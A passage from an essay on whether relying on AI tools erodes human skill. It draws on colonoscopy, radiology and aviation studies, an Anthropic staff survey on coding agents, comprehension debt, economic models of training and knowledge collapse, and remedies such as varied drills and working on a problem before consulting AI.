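The other seven doctors were less experienced. Their rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and fell to 36.3% afterward. After adjusting for which doctor did each colonoscopy, the researchers found no real change between the first and last phases. AI seems to have helped these doctors only while it was on. This result is less certain because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

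The Norwegian and Polish results could both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once people stop using the software. A temporary loss would fit a lapse in attention better than a loss of skill.

Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never came to rely on the software. It didn't help them find more polyps, and some doctors in the study found its sound signal particularly disturbing. People are unlikely to become dependent on a tool they mostly ignore, so the study is less reassuring about people who hand over a large part of their job.

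Researchers in Japan also found no decline in a larger group of doctors. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one center for three years after it installed AI in half its examination rooms. The study covered 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The researchers compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without it, matching the patients as closely as they could. When working without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept finding them at a high rate, and the others showed no significant change.

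Three years is long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary experience, which could hide some harm from AI. The matching was also imperfect. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it. *Reply to Henry and East* attributes this gap mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an otherwise favorable editorial, points out that the research team included developers of the software.

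| Study | Doctors | When they worked without AI | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | 19 experienced | On some days, while using AI on others | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | 6 experienced | After they stopped using AI | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | 7 less experienced | After they stopped using AI | 31.9% before, 36.3% after |
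| Okumura and colleagues, Japan | 53 of varying ability | In some rooms, while AI was on in others | No decline over three years |

The Norwegian figures count polyps of at least 5 millimeters and the Polish ones count adenomas, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Like the Polish doctors, the Japanese doctors used AI for only some patients, but they didn't get worse. This counts against the idea that alternating always does harm. Together, the three studies make a large and lasting loss of skill unlikely in this job, but a small or temporary drop is still quite possible.

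### Radiologists and pathologists

In radiology and pathology, researchers have mostly studied how people perform while using AI. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed the evidence on AI and doctors' diagnoses and found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish colonoscopy study, which he treats as an early signal rather than an established effect.

The radiology experiments he describes show how easily AI can mislead experts. In one, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. In another, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service looked at mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

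Those large effects don't show that anyone has lost a skill, since the same ten readers detected far more of the cancers when they worked alone.

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* has a similar limitation. Pathologists agreed with one another more when they had AI assistance, and the researchers wanted to know whether they still exercised independent judgment. That question concerns their work with AI, so answering it wouldn't show how well they would do alone after a year of using it. A Swedish hospital study, *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, also leaves open whether and how far AI will erode radiologists' skills.

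### What Anthropic's engineers worry about

Programmers who use coding agents could lose more practice than the Polish doctors did. A coding agent does nearly the whole job, while colonoscopy software marks a spot on a screen and the doctor still guides the camera and decides what to do. Researchers know much less about the programmers, though. Margondai and colleagues describe the evidence in software engineering as limited to industry usage data and self-report.

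The most detailed self-reports come from Anthropic, which published a study of its own staff in December 2025. It surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 and examined records of how employees used Claude Code. Employees said they used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of it.

Some engineers worried that their deeper technical skills were fading from disuse. Anthropic calls part of this problem a "paradox of supervision" because people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by using it. Bainbridge made a similar argument about industrial plants in 1983. One engineer worried more about being able to oversee AI safely than about being able to write code alone. Another sometimes solved problems by hand to stay in practice, even when Claude could have solved them.

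Others were more relaxed. Employees said that Claude let them work in areas they had known little about, so they may have been gaining some skills while losing others. Some saw the change as one more step away from the details of the machine, like the earlier move to programming languages that manage memory automatically. Few programmers today regret that they can't manage memory by hand. But those languages are so reliable at it that programmers rarely have to check the result, whereas Anthropic's engineers still had to check much of what Claude wrote.

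The study shows what these people feared, but Anthropic didn't test whether their skills had declined. The participants volunteered, weren't anonymous, and worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. This probably made them too positive about how much Claude helped. The effect on what they said about skill loss is less clear, since Anthropic gains little from reporting that its product may make engineers worse at their jobs.

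The engineers may have lost more skill than they realize, like the airline pilots who overrated their hand-flying. But an engineer who has to look up a command they used to know may feel rusty even though they can still design a system or trace a fault. The survey and interviews also date from August 2025, before people could hand AI jobs as large as they do now.

### Comprehension debt

One of Anthropic's engineers described a different loss. People who track down a difficult bug themselves learn how the system works by reading a lot of code and documentation unrelated to the bug. Claude takes them straight to the right place, so they learn less about the rest of the system.

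The engineer may be as good at debugging as ever but know less about this particular program, which is called comprehension debt. Skill decay is the loss of a general ability. If Ruth accepted C's forty tests without understanding them and changed jobs tomorrow, the debt would pass to whoever took over the calendar import, but if she had forgotten how to trace a fault, she would still have that problem in her new job.

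Skill loss and comprehension debt can each occur without the other. An excellent programmer who joins a new company understands almost nothing about its software in the first week. A programmer who hasn't written code for years may still know exactly why an old system works as it does, because they built it. The remedies also differ. Ruth could reduce her comprehension debt by spending an afternoon reading the calendar code with someone who knows it, but that wouldn't do much to restore a skill she had lost.

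Addy Osmani argues that comprehension debt is harder to notice than technical debt, which refers to shortcuts in code that make later changes more difficult. People notice technical debt because it tends to slow a team down, whereas comprehension debt can build up in tidy code that passes all its tests. The team may discover it only when something breaks and nobody can explain why.

Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher at the University of Victoria, calls much the same problem "cognitive debt". She described a student team in one of her courses that was building a product quickly. By the seventh or eighth week, the students could no longer make simple changes without breaking something else. They first blamed messy code, but the bigger problem was that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. This is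 only one student team, and teams had the same problem long before AI.

Storey draws on Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist who argued in 1985 that the most important part of a program is the theory of it in its programmers' minds. In Naur's view, a program dies when the people who hold that theory leave, even if the code and documents remain. A team that delegates its code to agents may never form such a theory. Agents can also help, because someone who has to change unfamiliar code can ask an agent to explain it. Whether this prevents the problem depends on whether people ask and can recognize a wrong explanation.

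Developers report the conditions in which comprehension debt would grow. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents write, and 65% had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. But neither answer measures how well people understand their own systems. Balepur and colleagues tested this by asking students about programs they had just built with an agent. Experienced developers might do better, especially with software they have worked on for years.

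Of the developers Wu and colleagues asked, 51% said they worked without an agent to understand a problem deeply or practice a skill. A single answer combined both reasons, so we can't tell whether these developers were trying to avoid comprehension debt or skill decay. More developers (59%) said they worked without an agent because doing the task themselves was quicker or easier. Those developers get some practice without planning to, but they will get less as agents become quicker and need less explanation.

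### The test nobody has run

None of these studies repeatedly tested the same people's unaided skills as they delegated work to background agents. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers from several leading AI conferences for 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling. The search may have missed relevant work, because psychologists and software engineering researchers are more likely to study deskilling and usually publish elsewhere.

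A good test would separate skill from knowledge of a particular system. If researchers took Ruth's agents away and timed her on the payment code, a poor result could mean that her debugging had gotten worse or that she no longer knew that code. To find out which, they could also give her a small, unfamiliar program with a planted fault. This problem doesn't arise in colonoscopy, because every patient is new to the doctor.

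The researchers would need to repeat the test every few months, using different faults of similar difficulty, and compare people who delegate most of their work with people who still do much of it by hand. If people's scores on two tests correlate at 0.7, and heavy delegation lowers scores by an extra 0.3 standard deviations over a year, about 105 people in each group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

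Finding people willing to work by hand would be harder. METR had trouble recruiting developers who would do even half of their tasks without AI, and those who agree may be unusually fond of coding or good at it. Researchers could instead randomly assign developers to one or two agent-free days a week and see whether they keep their skills better than colleagues who use agents every day. That would be easier to arrange, but if even one day a week is enough to preserve a skill, the study would tell us little about people who have no such days.

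The test should also measure how well developers judge an agent's work. A developer who has become slow at writing code may still be very good at spotting a change that looks right but isn't, which is the ability supervisors need most. If that ability lasted while coding skill faded, Anthropic's paradox of supervision would be much less of a problem.

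## When is a skill worth keeping, and what keeps it?

Even if a test showed that developers lose skill when they delegate to agents, they would still have to decide whether to do anything about it. Few drivers, for example, practice starting a car with a hand crank. A skill needs upkeep, like a backup generator, so it makes sense to ask whether it is worth the time spent practicing.

### What upkeep is worth

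Practice pays if:

yearly chance of needing the skill × loss that practice would avert > yearly cost of practice

Suppose Ruth needs 20 hours of practice a year to keep her ability to trace payment faults without an agent. At $100 an hour, that costs $2,000. Suppose also that each year there is a 2% chance of a fault the agents can't fix, and that her skill would then save the company $200,000. The practice is worth 2% of $200,000, or $4,000 a year, which is twice its cost. It would break even if the chance were 1%.

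If the company loses $500,000 unless Ruth finds the fault within a day, and practice raises her chance of finding it from 40% to 80%, practice saves the company an average of $200,000 per failure. It would save much less if a colleague who knew the code were always on call. A company therefore doesn't need everyone to stay in practice, though it probably needs more than one person to, since people take vacations and change jobs.

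The same reasoning applies to each extra hour. If the first ten hours raise Ruth's chance from 40% to 70%, they are worth $3,000 and cost $1,000. The next ten raise it to 80%, so they are worth $1,000, which is also what they cost. The company would be no worse off if she stopped after ten hours.

Here is the rule applied to three of her skills, with invented numbers:

| Skill | Chance of needing it in a year | Loss practice would avert | Value of practice | Cost of practice |
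|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing payment faults | 2% | $200,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Restoring the customer database from a backup | 1% | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $500 |
| Writing calendar tests by hand | 20% | $2,000 | $400 | $1,000 |

She is most likely to need the last skill, but it is the only one not worth practicing.

Nobody knows these chances exactly, but the break-even point is still useful because judging whether a failure is more likely than once a century is easier than estimating its exact chance. Better agents don't necessarily make practice pointless. If they halve the chance of a failure to 1% but leave Ruth so rusty that practice would save $300,000 when one happens, practice is worth $3,000, which is still more than it costs.

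The rule treats each year separately, which undervalues skills that are hard to regain. One person can often relearn a skill quickly, but a company will struggle to do so if everyone who could teach it has left. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) describes a model in which skill loss doesn't change the point at which a population adopts AI, but does affect whether people can go back to working without it. In a similar model in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), a population can get stuck with heavy AI use and low skill, but not if people keep enough practice while they work with AI.

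### Judging the machine's work

So far the rule counts Ruth's skill only as a backup, but she also uses it every day to judge agents' work. If she reviews 200 changes a month and two contain a serious fault, that makes 24 serious faults a year. If practice raises the share she catches from 50% to 55%, she catches 1.2 more a year. At $2,000 per missed fault, that saves $2,400, enough to pay for all 20 hours even if the emergency never comes.

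No study has measured how much coding by hand improves a developer's reviews, so the five points are a guess. There is some evidence from medicine that expertise helps. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 27 radiologists. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating only about 20% of the time, compared with 46% for very experienced readers. The groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right. But years of experience aren't the same as recent practice, and even the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the AI was.

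### Skills people can afford to lose

Some skills stop being useful because the machine that replaced them almost never fails, or because a failure does little harm. People can then spend the time they save on learning something else. Meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies, cited by Margondai and colleagues, found that students who used calculators got better at mathematics. The earlier one, by Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart, found an exception in fourth grade, where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average students' basic skills. That looks like never-skilling, and it suggests that the timing of calculator use matters.

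A skill can also become useful again. The US Navy largely stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars once they had GPS. The Naval Academy brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable GPS in a cyberattack. The Navy had come to think it was more likely to need the skill.

There is also little sign that digital technology has damaged people's minds in general. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) combined 57 studies of 411,430 older adults, whose average age was about 69 when the studies began. People who used digital technology had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment, so if 20% of non-users were impaired, about 10% of users would be. In studies that followed people over time, users' rate of cognitive decline was 26% lower.

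People whose minds are failing may give up their computers, which could also explain the link Benge and Scullin found between technology use and mental ability. The link remained after adjusting for health, education and similar factors, but they call for more work on which way the effect runs. They also studied general use of technology, such as computers and phones, and general mental ability rather than job skills. Someone can have an excellent memory at 75 and no longer be able to do the job they did at 40. Margondai and colleagues point out that earlier tools mostly took over storage and calculation, while generative AI can also take over composing the thought. They treat this as a reason AI might do more harm, not as evidence that it does.

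### Deskilling as a loss of control

Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, was more interested in who decides how work is done than in what workers can do. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), he argued that managers separate planning from doing. They collect what skilled workers know, move it into a planning office and divide the remaining work into simple jobs for lower-paid workers. Skilled workers lose the knowledge that had let them set their own pace and bargain over their pay. For example, machinists could have learned to write the programs for tape-controlled machine tools, but employers usually gave that work to someone else.

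Something similar could happen with agents. Many experienced users write reusable instruction files, which make a developer's work easier. But the employer can keep those files when the developer leaves, and may find the developer easier to replace.

Critics objected that Braverman paid too little attention to workers' resistance and to the new skilled jobs that technology creates. By one estimate, 60% of Americans working in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. A new title doesn't guarantee more skill or more say at work, but a trade can lose its skills while the workforce as a whole gains others. Benge and Scullin's results don't refute Braverman either, because mentally sharp people can still have no control over their jobs.

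His argument does expose a gap in the upkeep rule, which gives different results depending on whose losses it counts. If Ruth's pay falls because she is easier to replace, she loses money and her employer saves it. She may therefore have good reason to keep a skill that her employer would be willing to lose.

### Who pays for training?

Employers may also let workers lose skills that they and other employers will need. Suppose Ruth's practice is worth $4,000 a year to whichever company employs her, but there is a 60% chance that she will leave her employer before it needs the skill. Her employer can then expect only $1,600 of the benefit, so it won't spend $2,000 on the practice.

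The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that workers will pay for training in skills they can take to other employers, by accepting lower wages while they learn. This works badly for people who can't afford the lower wages. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke showed in 1999 why some firms do pay for such training: if a worker's wages rise more slowly than their skill, the firm keeps part of the gain.

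*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) applies these ideas to AI by modeling a firm that decides how much work to pass through an employee who is worse at it than the AI. Involving the employee lowers output now but builds skill that the firm may need when the AI fails. If employees can't change jobs, the firm involves the least skilled most, because they have the most to learn. If employees can leave and firms all pay similar wages, firms may compete by offering work that builds skill, which can make it more profitable to involve the more skilled employees instead.

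In Singh and colleagues' two-period model, job-hopping doesn't always discourage training, which corrects the simple story about Ruth. But in the same model, the people who most need practice could be the ones who stop getting it. Singh and colleagues prove these results but don't test them on real firms.

### Learning from worse mentors

Ruth's company might once have given a job like Agent C's forty calendar tests to a new graduate. The graduate would have taken longer, but would have learned how the calendar import works and asked Ruth about the odd cases. Agents are good at small, well-defined jobs, so companies may first automate the tasks that teach beginners.

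Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models what might follow. In the model, people are novices for one period and experts in the next. Each expert who produces anything needs several novices for routine work, and each novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for. Novices have no savings and can't borrow against their future pay, so they can pay for a good mentor only by working for little or nothing.

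The best experts each train more than one novice, so their skill spreads and output grows. If each expert has n novices, output grows by a factor of n^θ every period, where θ is larger if the best experts are much better than the rest. In Ide's example, n is 1.7 and θ is 0.5, so output grows by about 30% per period. When machines take over some of the novices' tasks, n falls to 1.2. Output jumps by 68%, because machines do these tasks twice as well and the freed novices allow less skilled experts to produce too. But growth slows to about 10% per period. After three periods, or roughly 30 years at the discount rate Ide uses, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the new machines, and the gap keeps widening.

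Automation does damage in this example because some novices now learn from worse experts and later become worse mentors, even though no novice loses a job. When the best experts automate, they don't account for the full value of their teaching, because novices can't pay them for it. Automation can therefore leave society worse off if people give enough weight to future income.

Ide chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the 30-year figure isn't a forecast. The result can also reverse if machines save the best experts enough time to run many more projects, because those experts may then take on more novices than before. In the basic model, novices also can't learn from AI. If a good assistant could explain the calendar code to any graduate who asked, it might spread Ruth's knowledge faster than she could.

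### A shrinking stock of shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) is about knowledge that everyone shares. In its model, people need both general knowledge, such as how payment systems work, and knowledge of their own situation, such as why one company's refunds are wrong, and each makes the other more useful. When people work out their own problem, they also add a little to what everyone knows, for example by posting the answer on a public website, but they get no reward for adding it.

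An agent that solves the specific problem reduces the reason to make the effort, so people contribute less. Meanwhile the world changes and old knowledge goes out of date. If the stock measures how precisely people know the general facts, it changes like this:

1 / next stock = 1 / (stock + contributions) + drift

Suppose the stock of general knowledge is 4, contributions are 1 and drift is 0.05. The next stock is then 1/(1/5 + 0.05) = 4, so it stays the same. If agents halve the contributions, the stock falls to about 3.7 in the next period and would eventually settle near 2.9. But people with less general knowledge also get less out of their own effort, so they put in less, and the stock falls further.

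Under some conditions it falls to zero, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. This can happen only if people's effort responds very strongly to its reward. Their formulas imply that a 1% drop in the reward for additional effort must cut effort by more than 4%. If effort is that responsive and agents' advice is accurate enough, collapse is the only possible outcome.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the result depends on how responsive effort is, which nobody has measured. It also criticizes the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. That assumption does seem too strong, and Acemoglu and colleagues relax it in an extension where AI produces some knowledge of its own. The stock of knowledge can still shrink a lot, but it no longer falls to zero. Public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow has fallen by 25%, which is some evidence for the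 first step of the argument. But a developer who used to post a question there may now get a good answer from a chatbot, so fewer posts don't necessarily mean that people know less.

One remedy in the paper is to deliberately make agents' advice less accurate, which few customers or governments would accept. Better sharing of people's findings always helps in the model and seems much more practical. Ruth could write up the cause of the refund fault for her colleagues, whoever found it.

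### Are beginners losing jobs?

Both models would be more worrying if companies had already stopped hiring beginners, but the evidence for that is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses US payroll records up to June 2026. Since November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in occupations highly exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in less exposed ones. This left their employment in the highly exposed occupations 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the others. Companies had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

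Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widespread, and the gaps are smaller in national surveys than in their data. Iscenko and Millet (2026) rejected AI as the explanation for an earlier version of the results.

Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that in France, hiring of young people on permanent contracts has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. But fewer contracts have ended too, and total employment doesn't differ significantly between firms that use AI heavily and other firms. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment in Canada generally grew whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. A later Canadian study, reported in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for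 decline in youth hiring*, also gives little evidence that young people have lost jobs because of AI.

However, employment figures don't measure what beginners learn. A graduate whose job is approving agents' work may learn less than one who had to write the tests. Ide notes that researchers also haven't tracked which firms and mentors young workers end up with, though his model depends on this.

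### What regulators require of pilots

Aviation regulators have had to decide how much practice to require. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported that pilots were making more manual flying errors and encouraged airlines to let them fly by hand in suitable conditions. The European regulator gave similar advice that year. Nobody has properly tested whether this advice preserved pilots' skills. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2016 that the FAA wasn't in a good position to know how often airline pilots flew by hand.

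Mandatory minimums for practice can be too low. US and European rules require airline pilots to have made three takeoffs and three landings in the past 90 days. The long-haul first officers in Haslbeck's project landed more than twice as often as required, but still flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Practice on real flights also carries a risk, as the tail strike at East Midlands shows, and under the upkeep rule that risk counts against keeping the skill.

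### Short, frequent and varied drills

Simulators remove most of the danger of practicing for emergencies. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand when airspeed readings are unreliable and to recover from a full stall, two situations that the crew of Air France 447 failed to handle.

How often people practice a skill strongly affects how well they keep it. In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019), Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned nurses to practice CPR on a manikin every one, three, six or twelve months. After a year, 58% of those who practiced monthly performed excellent CPR, compared with 26%, 21% and 15% of the other groups, respectively. This is among the best evidence for any of these remedies, but CPR follows fixed steps, unlike finding a software fault.

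Varied practice matters too, because real failures are rarely the ones people rehearsed. Casner's pilots who had practiced odd instrument readings did no better with a faulty altimeter. Landman and colleagues (2018), in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, gave one small group of pilots unpredictable and varied simulator problems and another group predictable ones. The first group coped better with a surprise afterward.

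For Ruth, the equivalent would be a copy of the payment system in which a colleague plants a different fault each month. Twenty hours a year allows about 100 minutes for each drill. Some software companies already break their own systems on purpose to rehearse for outages, but I know of no study testing whether such drills keep programmers' skills from fading.

### Days without AI

A regular day without agents is simpler to organize, and it gives people practice on real work. Short spells of manual work improved monitoring in flight simulators, and even occasional practice slows skill loss. The colonoscopy evidence is mixed, because doctors who alternated between working with and without AI got worse results in Poland but not in Japan.

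Days without AI may also cost more than they seem to. If Ruth worked without agents one day a week and got half as much done, she would lose about 200 hours of work a year, worth $20,000. The payment emergency alone justifies spending only $4,000. To be worth the money, the weekly day would have to improve her judgment of agents' work considerably or teach her something new. It makes more sense for a beginner, who has years to benefit from what they learn.

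### Trying first

Some employers restrict AI for beginners instead. Singh and colleagues list several such measures, including a minimum number of cases people must handle alone before they get access to AI, and rules that people commit to a judgment before consulting it. The oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they use AI.

Research on teaching supports trying first. *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 53 studies that compared students who tried a problem before the lesson with students who had the lesson first. Those who tried first later did better by about 0.36 standard deviations, even though they often failed to solve the problem. In the experiments with learners, students who left more of the thinking to AI also tended to learn less.

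Trying first can also make people better at rejecting bad advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people make decisions with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to decide before they saw its recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Together, these groups followed wrong recommendations less often than people who immediately got the recommendation with an explanation. But people tended to dislike the designs that helped them most, so many would probably switch them off if they could. The experiment measured decisions made with AI, so it doesn't show that anyone kept a skill.

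People can make their own attempt while a background agent runs. After starting A at 9:06, Ruth could have spent five minutes reading the refund code and writing down where she thought the fault was. When A asked to alter a database table at 9:38, she would have had her own theory to compare with the request. This would have given her some practice at tracing faults for about $8 worth of her time, though she would have started B and C five minutes later.
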